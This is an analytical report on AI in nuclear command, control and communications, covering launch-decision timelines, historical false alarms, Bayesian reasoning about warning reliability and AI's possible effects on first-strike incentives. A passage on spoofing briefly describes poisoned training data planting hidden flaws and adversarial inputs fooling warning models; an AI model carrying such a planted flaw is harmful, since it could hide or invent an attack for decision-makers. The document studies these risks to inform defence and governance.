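# AI in nuclear command and control: strategic stability, human control and the limits of estimating war risk

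## How nuclear forces are commanded and where AI is entering

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send or withhold the orders. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The United States is replacing NC3 equipment that dates from the Cold War, and artificial intelligence (AI) is coming in with the new equipment. So far AI is used mostly for supporting work such as sorting sensor data. Most nuclear-armed states say that a human will make any decision to use a nuclear weapon. The harder questions are about the minutes before that decision, when software can affect what the human knows and how long they have to think.

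Far more is public about the American system than about any other. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates that it consists of more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Together they must satisfy what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise. These demands can conflict, because a lock that stops an unauthorised launch can also malfunction or cause delay when the order is genuine.

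### From a missile launch to an order

Only the US president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, advises the president and helps to authenticate the order but is not in the chain of command for a launch. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the CRS expects that doubts about legality would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

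*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the launch decision minute by minute for a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, and the National Security Archive (2019) describes him as the most persistent and best-informed critic of keeping that force ready for immediate launch. Two commands carry out most of the steps in his timeline: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces.

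| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust and send the data to warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that missiles threaten North America: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends one |
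| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option to the Pentagon war room and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order's codes, target and unlock the missiles, and send the launch signal |
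| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

Much of the US launch process is prepared in advance. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds ready-made war plans. The codes that identify the president are on a card known as the "biscuit". Blair puts the launch order itself at half the length of a tweet.

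American practice calls for warning from at least two independent kinds of sensor, here satellites and radars, so that one faulty instrument cannot establish an attack by itself. In Blair's timeline, however, the STRATCOM briefing comes before radar confirmation, so the president would begin deliberating on satellite evidence alone. The radar evidence would arrive within the next few minutes.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary because analysts deduct different amounts of time for the other steps. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at less than ten. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best, after deducting the time needed to confirm the attack and launch the missiles. All three figures are inferred from procedure, since no president has ever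 faced this decision.

They also assume that a missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive from Russian territory. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in half that time. On Blair's schedule, it would land while the president was still deliberating, seven minutes before the first American missile left its silo. The whole procedure would have to be a third shorter for that first launch to coincide with the impact.

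The conference may also include fewer people than the diagram shows. In a 2018 article for the Arms Control Association, Blair reported that during exercises and real missile alerts over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes none of them joined the call. That would leave the president with the head of STRATCOM. After a mistaken launch order, bombers can turn back, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile in flight.

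### Launch on warning

The hurry comes from one option in particular. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. (The vocabulary is unsettled. Lewis uses "launch under attack" for the same thing, whereas Hays keeps that phrase for a launch after the first detonations.)

The option to launch on warning exists because missiles in silos cannot move and their locations are known, whereas bombers can take off on warning and submarines at sea are very hard to find. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) studied the matter for the Pentagon at Congress's request in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. They concluded that the pressure to fire the silo missiles would be high only if an enemy launched a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they thought extremely improbable. In most other cases,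 the submarines would preserve a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Successive administrations have therefore made it policy not to rely on launch on warning, though they have kept the ability to do it.

Chambers and colleagues also wanted to keep it, for the sake of deterrence. They argue that a disarming first strike would look more promising if Russia could be confident of destroying the silos, and that an American president with only minutes to decide is harder for Russian planners to predict. They recognised a second source of pressure, unrelated to the silos. A president who thought the command system might not survive could feel pushed to order a strike while the links still worked.

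The dispute is old and has divided people inside and outside government. The National Security Archive records that Richard Garwin, a physicist and government science adviser, saw the option as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. Present-day critics point to past false alarms and argue that a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president is already free to wait, and that no one would be likely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out surprise attack. This reply is good in calm periods but weaker in a crisis, when an attack is believable, and Chambers and colleagues themselves placed the greater risk of miscalculation in the middle of a conflict.

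### The other nuclear-armed states

Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian and American systems as vast Cold War networks, each with hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker. Russia also inherited a Soviet system meant to make retaliation possible after the loss of its leaders. China's network is simpler and has less old hardware, which makes current technology easier to install. China has declared since 1964 that it will not use nuclear weapons first, a policy that makes speed less important. In recent years, however, the US Defense Department has reported that China is moving towards a launch-on-warning posture of its own.

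India and Pakistan formally assign the decision to use nuclear weapons to committees. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also under the prime minister, but the military-run Strategic Plans Division handles nuclear matters in practice. Both countries have relatively few command posts and keep them close to the political centre, which raises the worry that one strike or breakdown could disable the whole system. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" telling submarine captains what to do if all contact with home is lost. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes North Korea's decision-making as almost entirely unknown to outsiders.

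### Three kinds of AI

Whether AI is already in nuclear command depends on what counts as AI. At least three different technologies go by the name.

The oldest type of AI consists of rules that people write by hand. A programmer might write a rule that triggers an alert when a heat source of a certain brightness climbs at a certain speed for a certain number of seconds. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rule to find out why the alarm sounded. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that nuclear planners have historically preferred these systems because their reasoning can be checked.

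A machine-learning classifier gets its rule from examples. Developers show it many sensor readings with labels such as "missile" and "not a missile", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Deep learning, which uses many layers of these numbers, is good at classifying images and signals when nobody could write the rule down. However, its reliability depends on the examples, and people can't trace the reason for an answer through its internal numbers as they could through a written rule.

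Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to a prompt. They can summarise a report, propose a course of action or argue for one, so their possible errors are much harder to list in advance than those of a classifier, which can only choose among the labels its developers gave it.

### What is in use, what is planned and what is guesswork

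Much of the evidence about AI in American NC3 comes from think tanks and official testimony, because the detailed rules for approving NC3 systems are secret. The most careful general account is the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes a February 2025 workshop with 30 participants from government, research institutes and philanthropy. It reports that the United States uses rule-based AI at several points in its nuclear forces, is probably exploring machine learning, and may or may not be considering generative models such as language models.

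Warning has the longest record of automation. Computers were processing air-defence radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s, Hays writes, satellites were automatically distinguishing missile plumes from the background by their infrared signature. Mishra and Reiner report that missile warning still relies on rule-based software, whose findings human operators validate. Press reports in 2021 described a newer NORAD tool, Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. This is a documented use of modern AI in the command that watches for nuclear attack, but it does not show that a trained model judges whether an attack is under way. A Missile Defense Agency admiral said in 2021 that the agency had experimented with algorithms for telling missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings. Automatic fusion of American and allied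 radar data is still only planned, in the hope that it will reduce false alarms. One institutional obstacle is that the large constellations of cheaper satellites now being launched have not gone through the strict nuclear certification that the existing infrared satellites did, so it is unclear how much weight their data should carry when someone has to decide whether to alert the president.

The standard example of AI in intelligence analysis is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to detect objects in surveillance data for conventional warfare. In November 2024 General Anthony Cotton, as commander of STRATCOM, argued that AI could process streams of surveillance data far faster than existing methods. He was making a case for adoption, which doesn't show that STRATCOM had adopted it. Using AI to predict what an adversary will do is still conjecture, and participants in the Federation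 of American Scientists' workshop counted it among the risky uses.

They were similarly wary of using AI in planning and targeting, where staff prepare the options a president would see. A useful model would need a lot of factual data about an adversary's capabilities, but much of what planners have is theory or inference. Saltini and colleagues project that AI might re-rank targets as new intelligence arrives. STRATCOM already adapts its plans during a crisis, but what part AI plays in that, if any, is not public.

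Official language has changed most on decision-support systems, meaning software that sorts information, predicts outcomes or proposes options for a human who decides. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review promised only new technology for displaying and analysing information. In March 2025, Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM "will use" AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with humans keeping the authority. Mishra and Reiner see this as a crucial shift. The stated intent has certainly changed, but in the same testimony Cotton asked for data scientists and said there was still a gap to bridge before AI could enter the nuclear architecture. Hays, writing in January 2026, found no explicit American decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. His own suggestions, such as software that simulates an adversary's reactions during a crisis, are for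 future systems.

The role of language models in nuclear command is the least certain. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that researchers at three US nuclear weapons laboratories would use its models, and Anthropic has worked with the agency that oversees those laboratories to evaluate the nuclear knowledge and risks of its Claude models. Saltini and colleagues conclude from these facts and STRATCOM's statements that the integration of cutting-edge AI is "highly likely" to have begun. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because a laboratory can study weapons physics with a language model, or test the model for dangerous knowledge, without anyone connecting it to the system that warns a president or carries an order.

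Proposed communications software would detect jamming or damage and reroute messages faster than an operator could. According to Hays, the satellites due to replace the current secure communications fleet by the 2030s should have room for AI, but this is only a provision in their design. AI for cyber defence is at the research stage. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been developing autonomous programs to protect critical military networks. In maintenance, narrow AI is already used to predict equipment failures, according to Mishra and Reiner, and the workshop participants agreed that this carried little risk and might make the weapons safer.

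Much of the American nuclear command system is too old to run current AI, which slows adoption. The workshop participants knew of no official American method for evaluating proposed uses of AI, and they saw the delay as a chance to settle the rules first. Little comparable detail is available about the other eight nuclear-armed states.

### Why militaries want these tools

Satellites, radars and intelligence services now produce more data than analysts can read. Cotton's military case for AI, as Saltini and colleagues report it, is that it can combine this data into a single picture, share it with allies and help commanders decide faster than their opponents. In communications, the argument is only about speed, because people cannot reroute a network under attack as fast as an attacker's software can disrupt it. Hays makes a case based on caution, arguing that AI, if designed and operated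 correctly, could make warning data clearer, and that earlier certainty would leave time for a longer conference with more people.

Blair's timeline gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. The likeliest savings are in the first nine minutes, when staff interpret the satellite data, reach the president and prepare the briefing. Some of that time goes to finding people and getting them on a secure line, which better data analysis would not speed up. AI cannot lengthen a missile's flight or make a ground radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. It could also cut little from the launch procedure for land-based missiles, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, puts at two minutes.

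A minute saved in assessment could give the president more time to think, or it could lead a commander to act a minute sooner. Official statements tend to promise both more time to decide and faster decisions, although these are different goals. Some of the workshop participants feared that AI analysis would encourage quicker choices and speed up a conflict, leaving leaders with less time than before. They also noted that there are other ways to gain time, including changes of doctrine, and that nobody had compared these with AI. Chambers and colleagues, who favoured better tools for presenting information to a president, argued that extra minutes are worth having only if they lead to better decisions.

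### The setting at the end of 2026

These choices come as the United States is rebuilding its nuclear command system. It is developing new missile-warning satellites, ground systems to process their data, secure communications satellites, and a successor to the E-4B, the aircraft from which a president could command the forces if the centres on the ground were destroyed. The rebuilding replaces analogue equipment with digital networks, which makes AI easier to add and gives hackers more to attack. China is enlarging its arsenal towards the size of the American and Russian ones, and both China and Russia are fielding weapons that could attack the satellites the United States relies on for missile warning.

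New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and China was never a party. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and it provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. American and Russian planners now have to use their own intelligence to estimate some of what the other side used to declare.

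## False warning: why a rare attack is hard to detect reliably

A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. A missed attack is a real one that the warning system fails to report, or reports too late. With any given sensor, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. For example, an infrared satellite has to distinguish the heat of a rocket engine from sunlit clouds and other sources that look similar. Setting a low threshold for reporting a bright spot produces more reports of clouds, while setting a high one may cause operators to overlook a dim missile. Reducing both errors at once requires a better sensor or a better reading of the same data, which advocates of AI hope to provide.

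The United States has leaned towards sensitivity. In their 1980 report to the Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater called the balance "a continuing problem". In 1979 and the first half of 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, to assess detections of possible threats to North America. Four incidents led to a conference of more senior officers. In one, a radar had mistaken a falling rocket body for a missile, and in another, a Soviet training launch seemed to be heading for the United States. Faults inside the warning system caused the other two.

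### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. The press, briefed by the Pentagon, reported that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), this was a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and its output entered the live display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. NORAD's commander was unsure whether to blame a person, a computer or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. A separate test site set up afterwards cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile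 Warning System* (1981), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO).

Officers recognised the alarm as false because the satellites and radars were detecting no launches. Their screens were little help because, as Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the data looked like an all-out attack and appeared at several command posts at once, so it did not seem to be a local fault. But the command posts were all displaying the same simulation, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack.

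Accounts differ on how long the doubt lasted. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had thought a false warning very probable almost from the start. According to documents later released by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens that an attack was under way. Accounts also differ on the date of the best-known scene, in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to wake President Carter with news of 2,200 incoming missiles when an aide rang to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates this call to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980.

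Early that June morning, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed no launches. The fault was in the link between them. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile count. A faulty 46-cent chip was changing some of the zeros to twos. The command post crews worked out within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible plan of attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD then changed the test message and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC's duty officers got new instructions to compare NORAD's data with what they received directly from the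 sensors.

The chip remains the official explanation, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. The danger is more disputed. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The senators also asked whether crews busy tracing stray data would have missed a real attack that followed.

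The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a sensor error. Shortly after midnight, a recently introduced satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more. The system's designers had taken pride in leaving the assessment to computers, but Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that had to validate such alarms, judged this one false. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also recalled, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard project, that Soviet ground radars had seen nothing. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructed the probable cause: the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana had lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different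 angle, so that one reflection could not trigger false readings on both.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. The popular story that he prevented a nuclear war assumes that Soviet leaders would have fired on a satellite alarm, even though the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack. At least three higher levels of command also stood between Petrov's bunker and any decision. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a more limited danger. It says the alarm could have led to a "preliminary command", which would have readied the command chain to pass on a launch order.

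No equipment failed in the Norwegian incident. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, to study the northern lights. It climbed to 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. Russian operators correctly detected a large rocket but did not know what it was. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, its altitude and range resembled those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the Center writes that the notice never reached the warning crew. Someone may instead have filed it as routine after more than 600 earlier launches from the same site, without noticing that this rocket would be much bigger.

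The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". However, Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) cites several sources for the view that officials in Moscow quickly saw the mistake. In the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), Pavel Podvig, a co-author of the Petrov reconstruction, rates the danger at three out of ten and suggests that the briefcase scene was staged. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, saw no danger. Analysts who use near misses to estimate the risk of war have to choose between such judgements.

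### How much an alarm proves

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people could expose the false alarm by consulting a source that the fault had not touched. Bayes's rule shows how much such a source is worth. It gives the probability that an attack is under way, given that an alarm has sounded:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given", and a probability written with it is called a conditional probability. P(attack) is the base rate, the probability of an attack before considering the alarm.

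The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that an attack has a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 on a given day. A satellite system catches 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over a million days, which is more than 2,700 years, there would be about one attack, and the satellite would almost certainly catch it. There would also be about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean an attack only about 1% of the time:

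(0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.01

Now suppose that officers also have an equally accurate radar, and that they believe an alarm only when both the satellite and the radar report an attack. If the errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from the satellite makes one from the radar no more likely, the radar would confirm only 1 in 10,000 of the satellite's false alarms. That leaves 0.01 false alarms in a million days against one real attack, so an alarm from both would mean an attack about 99% of the time. But if the radar confirms one in ten of the satellite's false alarms, ten remain in the million days, and the probability of an attack is only about 9%. The probability is lower because the two instruments are wrong together more often, even though each is as accurate as before.

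Waiting for both instruments to agree makes a missed attack more likely, because an attack now goes unreported if either one misses it. If these misses are also independent, the chance of a missed attack roughly doubles, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Waiting also delays the warning by minutes, until the radar can detect the missile.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on the base rate of attacks. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per day, an alarm from the satellite alone would be real about 91% of the time. Sagan's objection matters because officers who believed war was that likely would have good reason to trust an alarm caused by a bright cloud or faulty chip, even though they would dismiss the same alarm in a quiet month.

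Operators usually know more than whether an alarm has sounded, and Bayes's rule applies to what else they know too. A glitch could easily make five missiles appear on a screen, while Petrov's instructors had told him that a real American attack would be massive. The small number was therefore evidence of a glitch. But this inference depended on the accuracy of what he had learned about American plans, and a real attack with five missiles would have looked the same to him.

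### What AI would change

Saltini and colleagues expect that fusing sensor data with AI will reduce false alarms, but the example supports this only in part. A model that made the satellite's false alarms ten times rarer would raise the probability that a lone alarm signals a real attack from 1% to 9%, which is still far from proof. Data of a different kind could help much more. In 1983, software that calculated the sun's position could have pointed to an innocent explanation at once, as could software in 1995 that matched the rocket against a list of announced launches. Ordinary written rules could do either job, though a trained model might find explanations that nobody had listed.

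However, combining data can also make the sources less independent. SAC's crews could tell in June 1980 that something was wrong partly because NORAD's data and the sensors' own data reached them separately. If one model reads both satellite and radar data and gives officers a single assessment, a flaw in the model can corrupt both readings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model cuts each sensor's false alarms to 1 day in 100,000, but that one in ten of the satellite's false alarms also appears in the radar reading. An alarm from both would then be real about 50% of the time, compared with 99% for the cruder instruments with independent errors. To keep the benefit of the better readings, officers would still need a check that does not pass through the model.

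The developers of such a model would also have no real attack to train it on. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train AI systems effectively. Satellites have recorded many test launches, from which a model could learn what a single missile looks like. But developers would have to simulate a mass attack with jamming and decoys, so the model would learn what they imagine such an attack to be like.

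The 1979 alarm came from a simulation of this sort, and a model trained on similar scenarios might well have confirmed it. A smaller error occurred during a radar test in March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's declassified memorandum *False Events* records that the system treated one simulated target as real, and that NORAD convened a conference a minute after the simulation began.

Scarce data can also make a model's stated confidence misleading. Developers often train a classifier on examples in which the rare event is much more common than in reality, because otherwise the training set would contain too few cases of it. If half the training examples were attacks, 99.99% of the invented satellite's alarms would be right on that set, but only 1% would be right in service, with one attack in a million days. A confidence of "99.99%" on an officer's screen would therefore be true only of the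 training set. Engineers can correct the figure for the real base rate, but nobody knows that rate for nuclear attack.

Language models can also present false statements fluently and confidently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists this among the main technical risks, along with automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

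The errors described so far are accidental, but an adversary could also cause errors deliberately. Spoofing means feeding a system false signals, and AI gives attackers new ways to do it. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns of poisoned training data, which can plant a hidden flaw in a model for later use, and of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model misread them. These methods could hide a real attack or invent one. Calculations that assume independent errors don't apply here, because a capable attacker would try to fool the satellite and the radar together. Attackers can deceive rule-based software too, but the effects of corrupted data are harder to trace in an opaque model and, as Su and colleagues point out, can lead to dangerous decisions.

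### Catching the errors of people and machines

Advocates of AI can fairly reply that the existing systems also make mistakes, and that an officer less careful than Petrov might have passed the alarm on. Software also does not get tired, and in 1979 or 1980 a program monitoring the whole network could have noticed almost immediately that the command posts were showing missiles that no sensor had detected.

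The history supports this reply, though it does not show that the program has to be AI. After June 1980, NORAD added conventional software that traced each message through the system to confirm that what went out matched what had come in. A trained model would be worth adding if it caught faults that nobody had thought to write a check for, and there may be many of these. GAO warned in 1981 that no system could cover every exception, and testified in 1985 that the false events had continued despite the repairs.

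To test the claim, evaluators could run a model alongside the existing system for several years without letting it raise or cancel an alert. They would replay recorded false alarms, introduce hardware faults and add simulated attacks designed by people who had no part in training the model. Specialists would also try to deceive it. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes this kind of deception test, along with trials on realistic data and with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Having the same crews work some trials with the model and some without it would show whether it improved their judgement. The evaluators would need to check that the model did not miss more attacks or take longer. They would also need to measure how often it and the existing sensors were wrong at the same time, because even a model with a low error rate would add little if it repeated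 the sensors' mistakes.

When a warning system has run for some number of days without a false alarm, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true daily false-alarm rate is below about three divided by that number. The system would therefore have to run live for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm to show that they occur on fewer than 1 day in 10,000. Testing it on old recordings can shorten the wait, because they contain many ordinary days and many known false alarms. But this testing can't measure how often the system would miss a nuclear attack, because no recording contains one.

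## Strategic stability: could AI make striking first or escalating more tempting?

Even if its warning systems never made a mistake, a government might use nuclear weapons because it feared losing them or misread its opponent's actions. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race for more arms (arms-race stability). A state can gain one at the expense of the other. If it doubles its fleet of missile submarines, it has less to fear from a surprise attack, but its rival may build more weapons in response. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that rivals in a stable relationship can still go to war if one of them deliberately chooses to.

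Wars can also escalate without anyone intending it. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, a human error or an unauthorised act. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee that the other will regard the act as crossing a threshold. For example, a navy might sink a submarine in a conventional war without realising that it carried nuclear missiles. In deliberate escalation, by contrast, a leader knowingly crosses a threshold, perhaps by using one nuclear weapon to stop an advancing army.

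### When a first strike looks attractive

Suppose a leader thinks that an opponent will attack with probability p. Let S be the damage the leader's country would suffer if the opponent struck first, and F the damage it would suffer from retaliation if it struck first itself. Waiting costs p × S on average, while striking first costs F for certain. Striking first therefore reduces the expected damage only if

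p > F ÷ S

When both sides have a second-strike capability, F is nearly as large as S. If F is 90 and S is 100 on some scale of damage, the leader would have to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming before striking first. If a first strike could destroy most of the opponent's weapons, F might fall to 30, and the leader would only have to be just over 30% sure. The opponent can do the same calculation, which gives it reason to raise its own estimate of p. Real leaders also have moral and political reasons not to start a nuclear war, but in this situation they would have to rely on those reasons more.

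According to the best-known argument about AI and strategic stability, AI will reduce F. The argument has four premises: AI will help a state find its opponent's submarines and mobile missiles; the state will be able to destroy what it finds; its missile defences will stop the few weapons that survive; and an opponent that sees this coming will feel pressure to fire early.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

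In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment aimed to use rule-based AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile launchers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes this project and three workshops that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, held in 2017. At one workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on generating realistic fake data, thought the opponent could fool the tracker.

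The most detailed recent version of this argument is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), an opinion article by a think-tank fellow. Pimpale expects AI to matter mainly by making satellites, underwater drones and interceptors much cheaper to design and build by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines and track mobile launchers on land. Other satellites would search with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light and, according to Pimpale, can detect submarines down to 200 metres. Drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found.

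Physics limits each of these methods. Radar waves barely penetrate seawater, so a radar satellite can detect only what a submarine does to the surface, and a slow, deep submarine in rough water disturbs it least. Clouds block lidar. Pimpale accepts that radar detects wakes only in certain conditions and that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily. His scheme therefore depends on drones that can't yet operate with enough autonomy. Better software can pick out faint signals that people have overlooked, but only if they reached the sensor.

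Searching an ocean for a few submarines can also produce mostly false contacts, for the same reason that false warnings of attack are so common: the real thing is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that satellites search ten million square kilometres for ten submarines, and that the software wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 100,000 empty square kilometres. Each sweep would produce about 100 false contacts and at most ten real ones. Repeated sweeps and drones could eliminate many of the false contacts, but the attacker would need to confirm the positions of all the submarines at once and keep them up to date.

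A disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons. If an attacker had a 90% chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would sink all ten only about 35% of the time. Even with a 99% chance for each, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived to retaliate. The chances would probably not be independent, because the attacker would use the same sensors and software against every submarine, so one unanticipated countermeasure could save the whole fleet. The attacker also could not rehearse the complete operation beforehand.

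Defenders can build decoys, jam sensors, attack the links that carry the data, or alter what a sensor detects so that a trained model misclassifies it. RAND's workshop participants disagreed about how well such deception would work, and its effectiveness may change as both sides adapt. AI could well make submarines harder to hide without making them reliably detectable.

### Destroying what has been found

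A mobile launcher can drive away while a missile is in flight. At 30 kilometres an hour, it can be up to five kilometres from its last known position after ten minutes and up to 15 kilometres after half an hour, so the area the attacker has to cover can be up to nine times as large after half an hour as after ten minutes. Faster image analysis does not shorten the flight, although a weapon that received new target data on the way could correct its course.

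Geist and Lohn used a RAND model to estimate how many warheads an attacker would need to destroy each mobile launcher. Trident missiles launched from submarines, with a flight time of ten minutes, would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads. (A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.) Destroying a hundred launchers would thus take 300 of the larger warheads, about a fifth of the warheads New START allowed each side to deploy. Cruise missiles fired from nearby could destroy a launcher with one or two warheads, but the attacker would first have to move them close to the opponent's territory, where they would cause alarm. Pimpale calls mobile launchers easy to destroy once their positions are known. The RAND model supports this only for weapons that arrive within minutes or can be steered to a moving target.

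Missile defence is supposed to stop whatever survives. Pimpale envisages tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and points to Golden Dome, the system the United States is pursuing. The traditional objection is that interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. If a missile costs $1 million and its interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles can overwhelm the defence for a tenth of the money. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this ratio for the country with the better AI.

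Pimpale's example has the interceptor's price falling a hundredfold, to $100,000, but he forecasts that costs will fall about tenfold, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. At the two launch companies whose accounts he cites, research and administration made up between 49% and 69% of spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by half to two-thirds. The rest of the reduction would have to come from production, which includes materials and physical labour. Pimpale expects savings there too, because design and testing make up most of the price of specialised parts. His argument also requires that the other side's missiles and decoys do not become cheaper.

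States can also build weapons to get past the defences. Russia has been developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could stay in the air for a long time. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon, despite growing American defences. In a section it labels speculative, the paper argues that such a missile could strengthen stability by making retaliation more certain. But if Russia launched it early in a crisis to keep it safe, the United States could mistake the launch for the start of an attack.

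### Whether fear is enough

Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to look capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works. Their argument is persuasive when applied to the state that fears losing its weapons, because that state needs only to doubt that enough of them would survive. It is less persuasive when applied to the attacker, which would have to be confident of destroying almost all of them. A mediocre tracking system could therefore frighten one side without giving the other a usable first strike.

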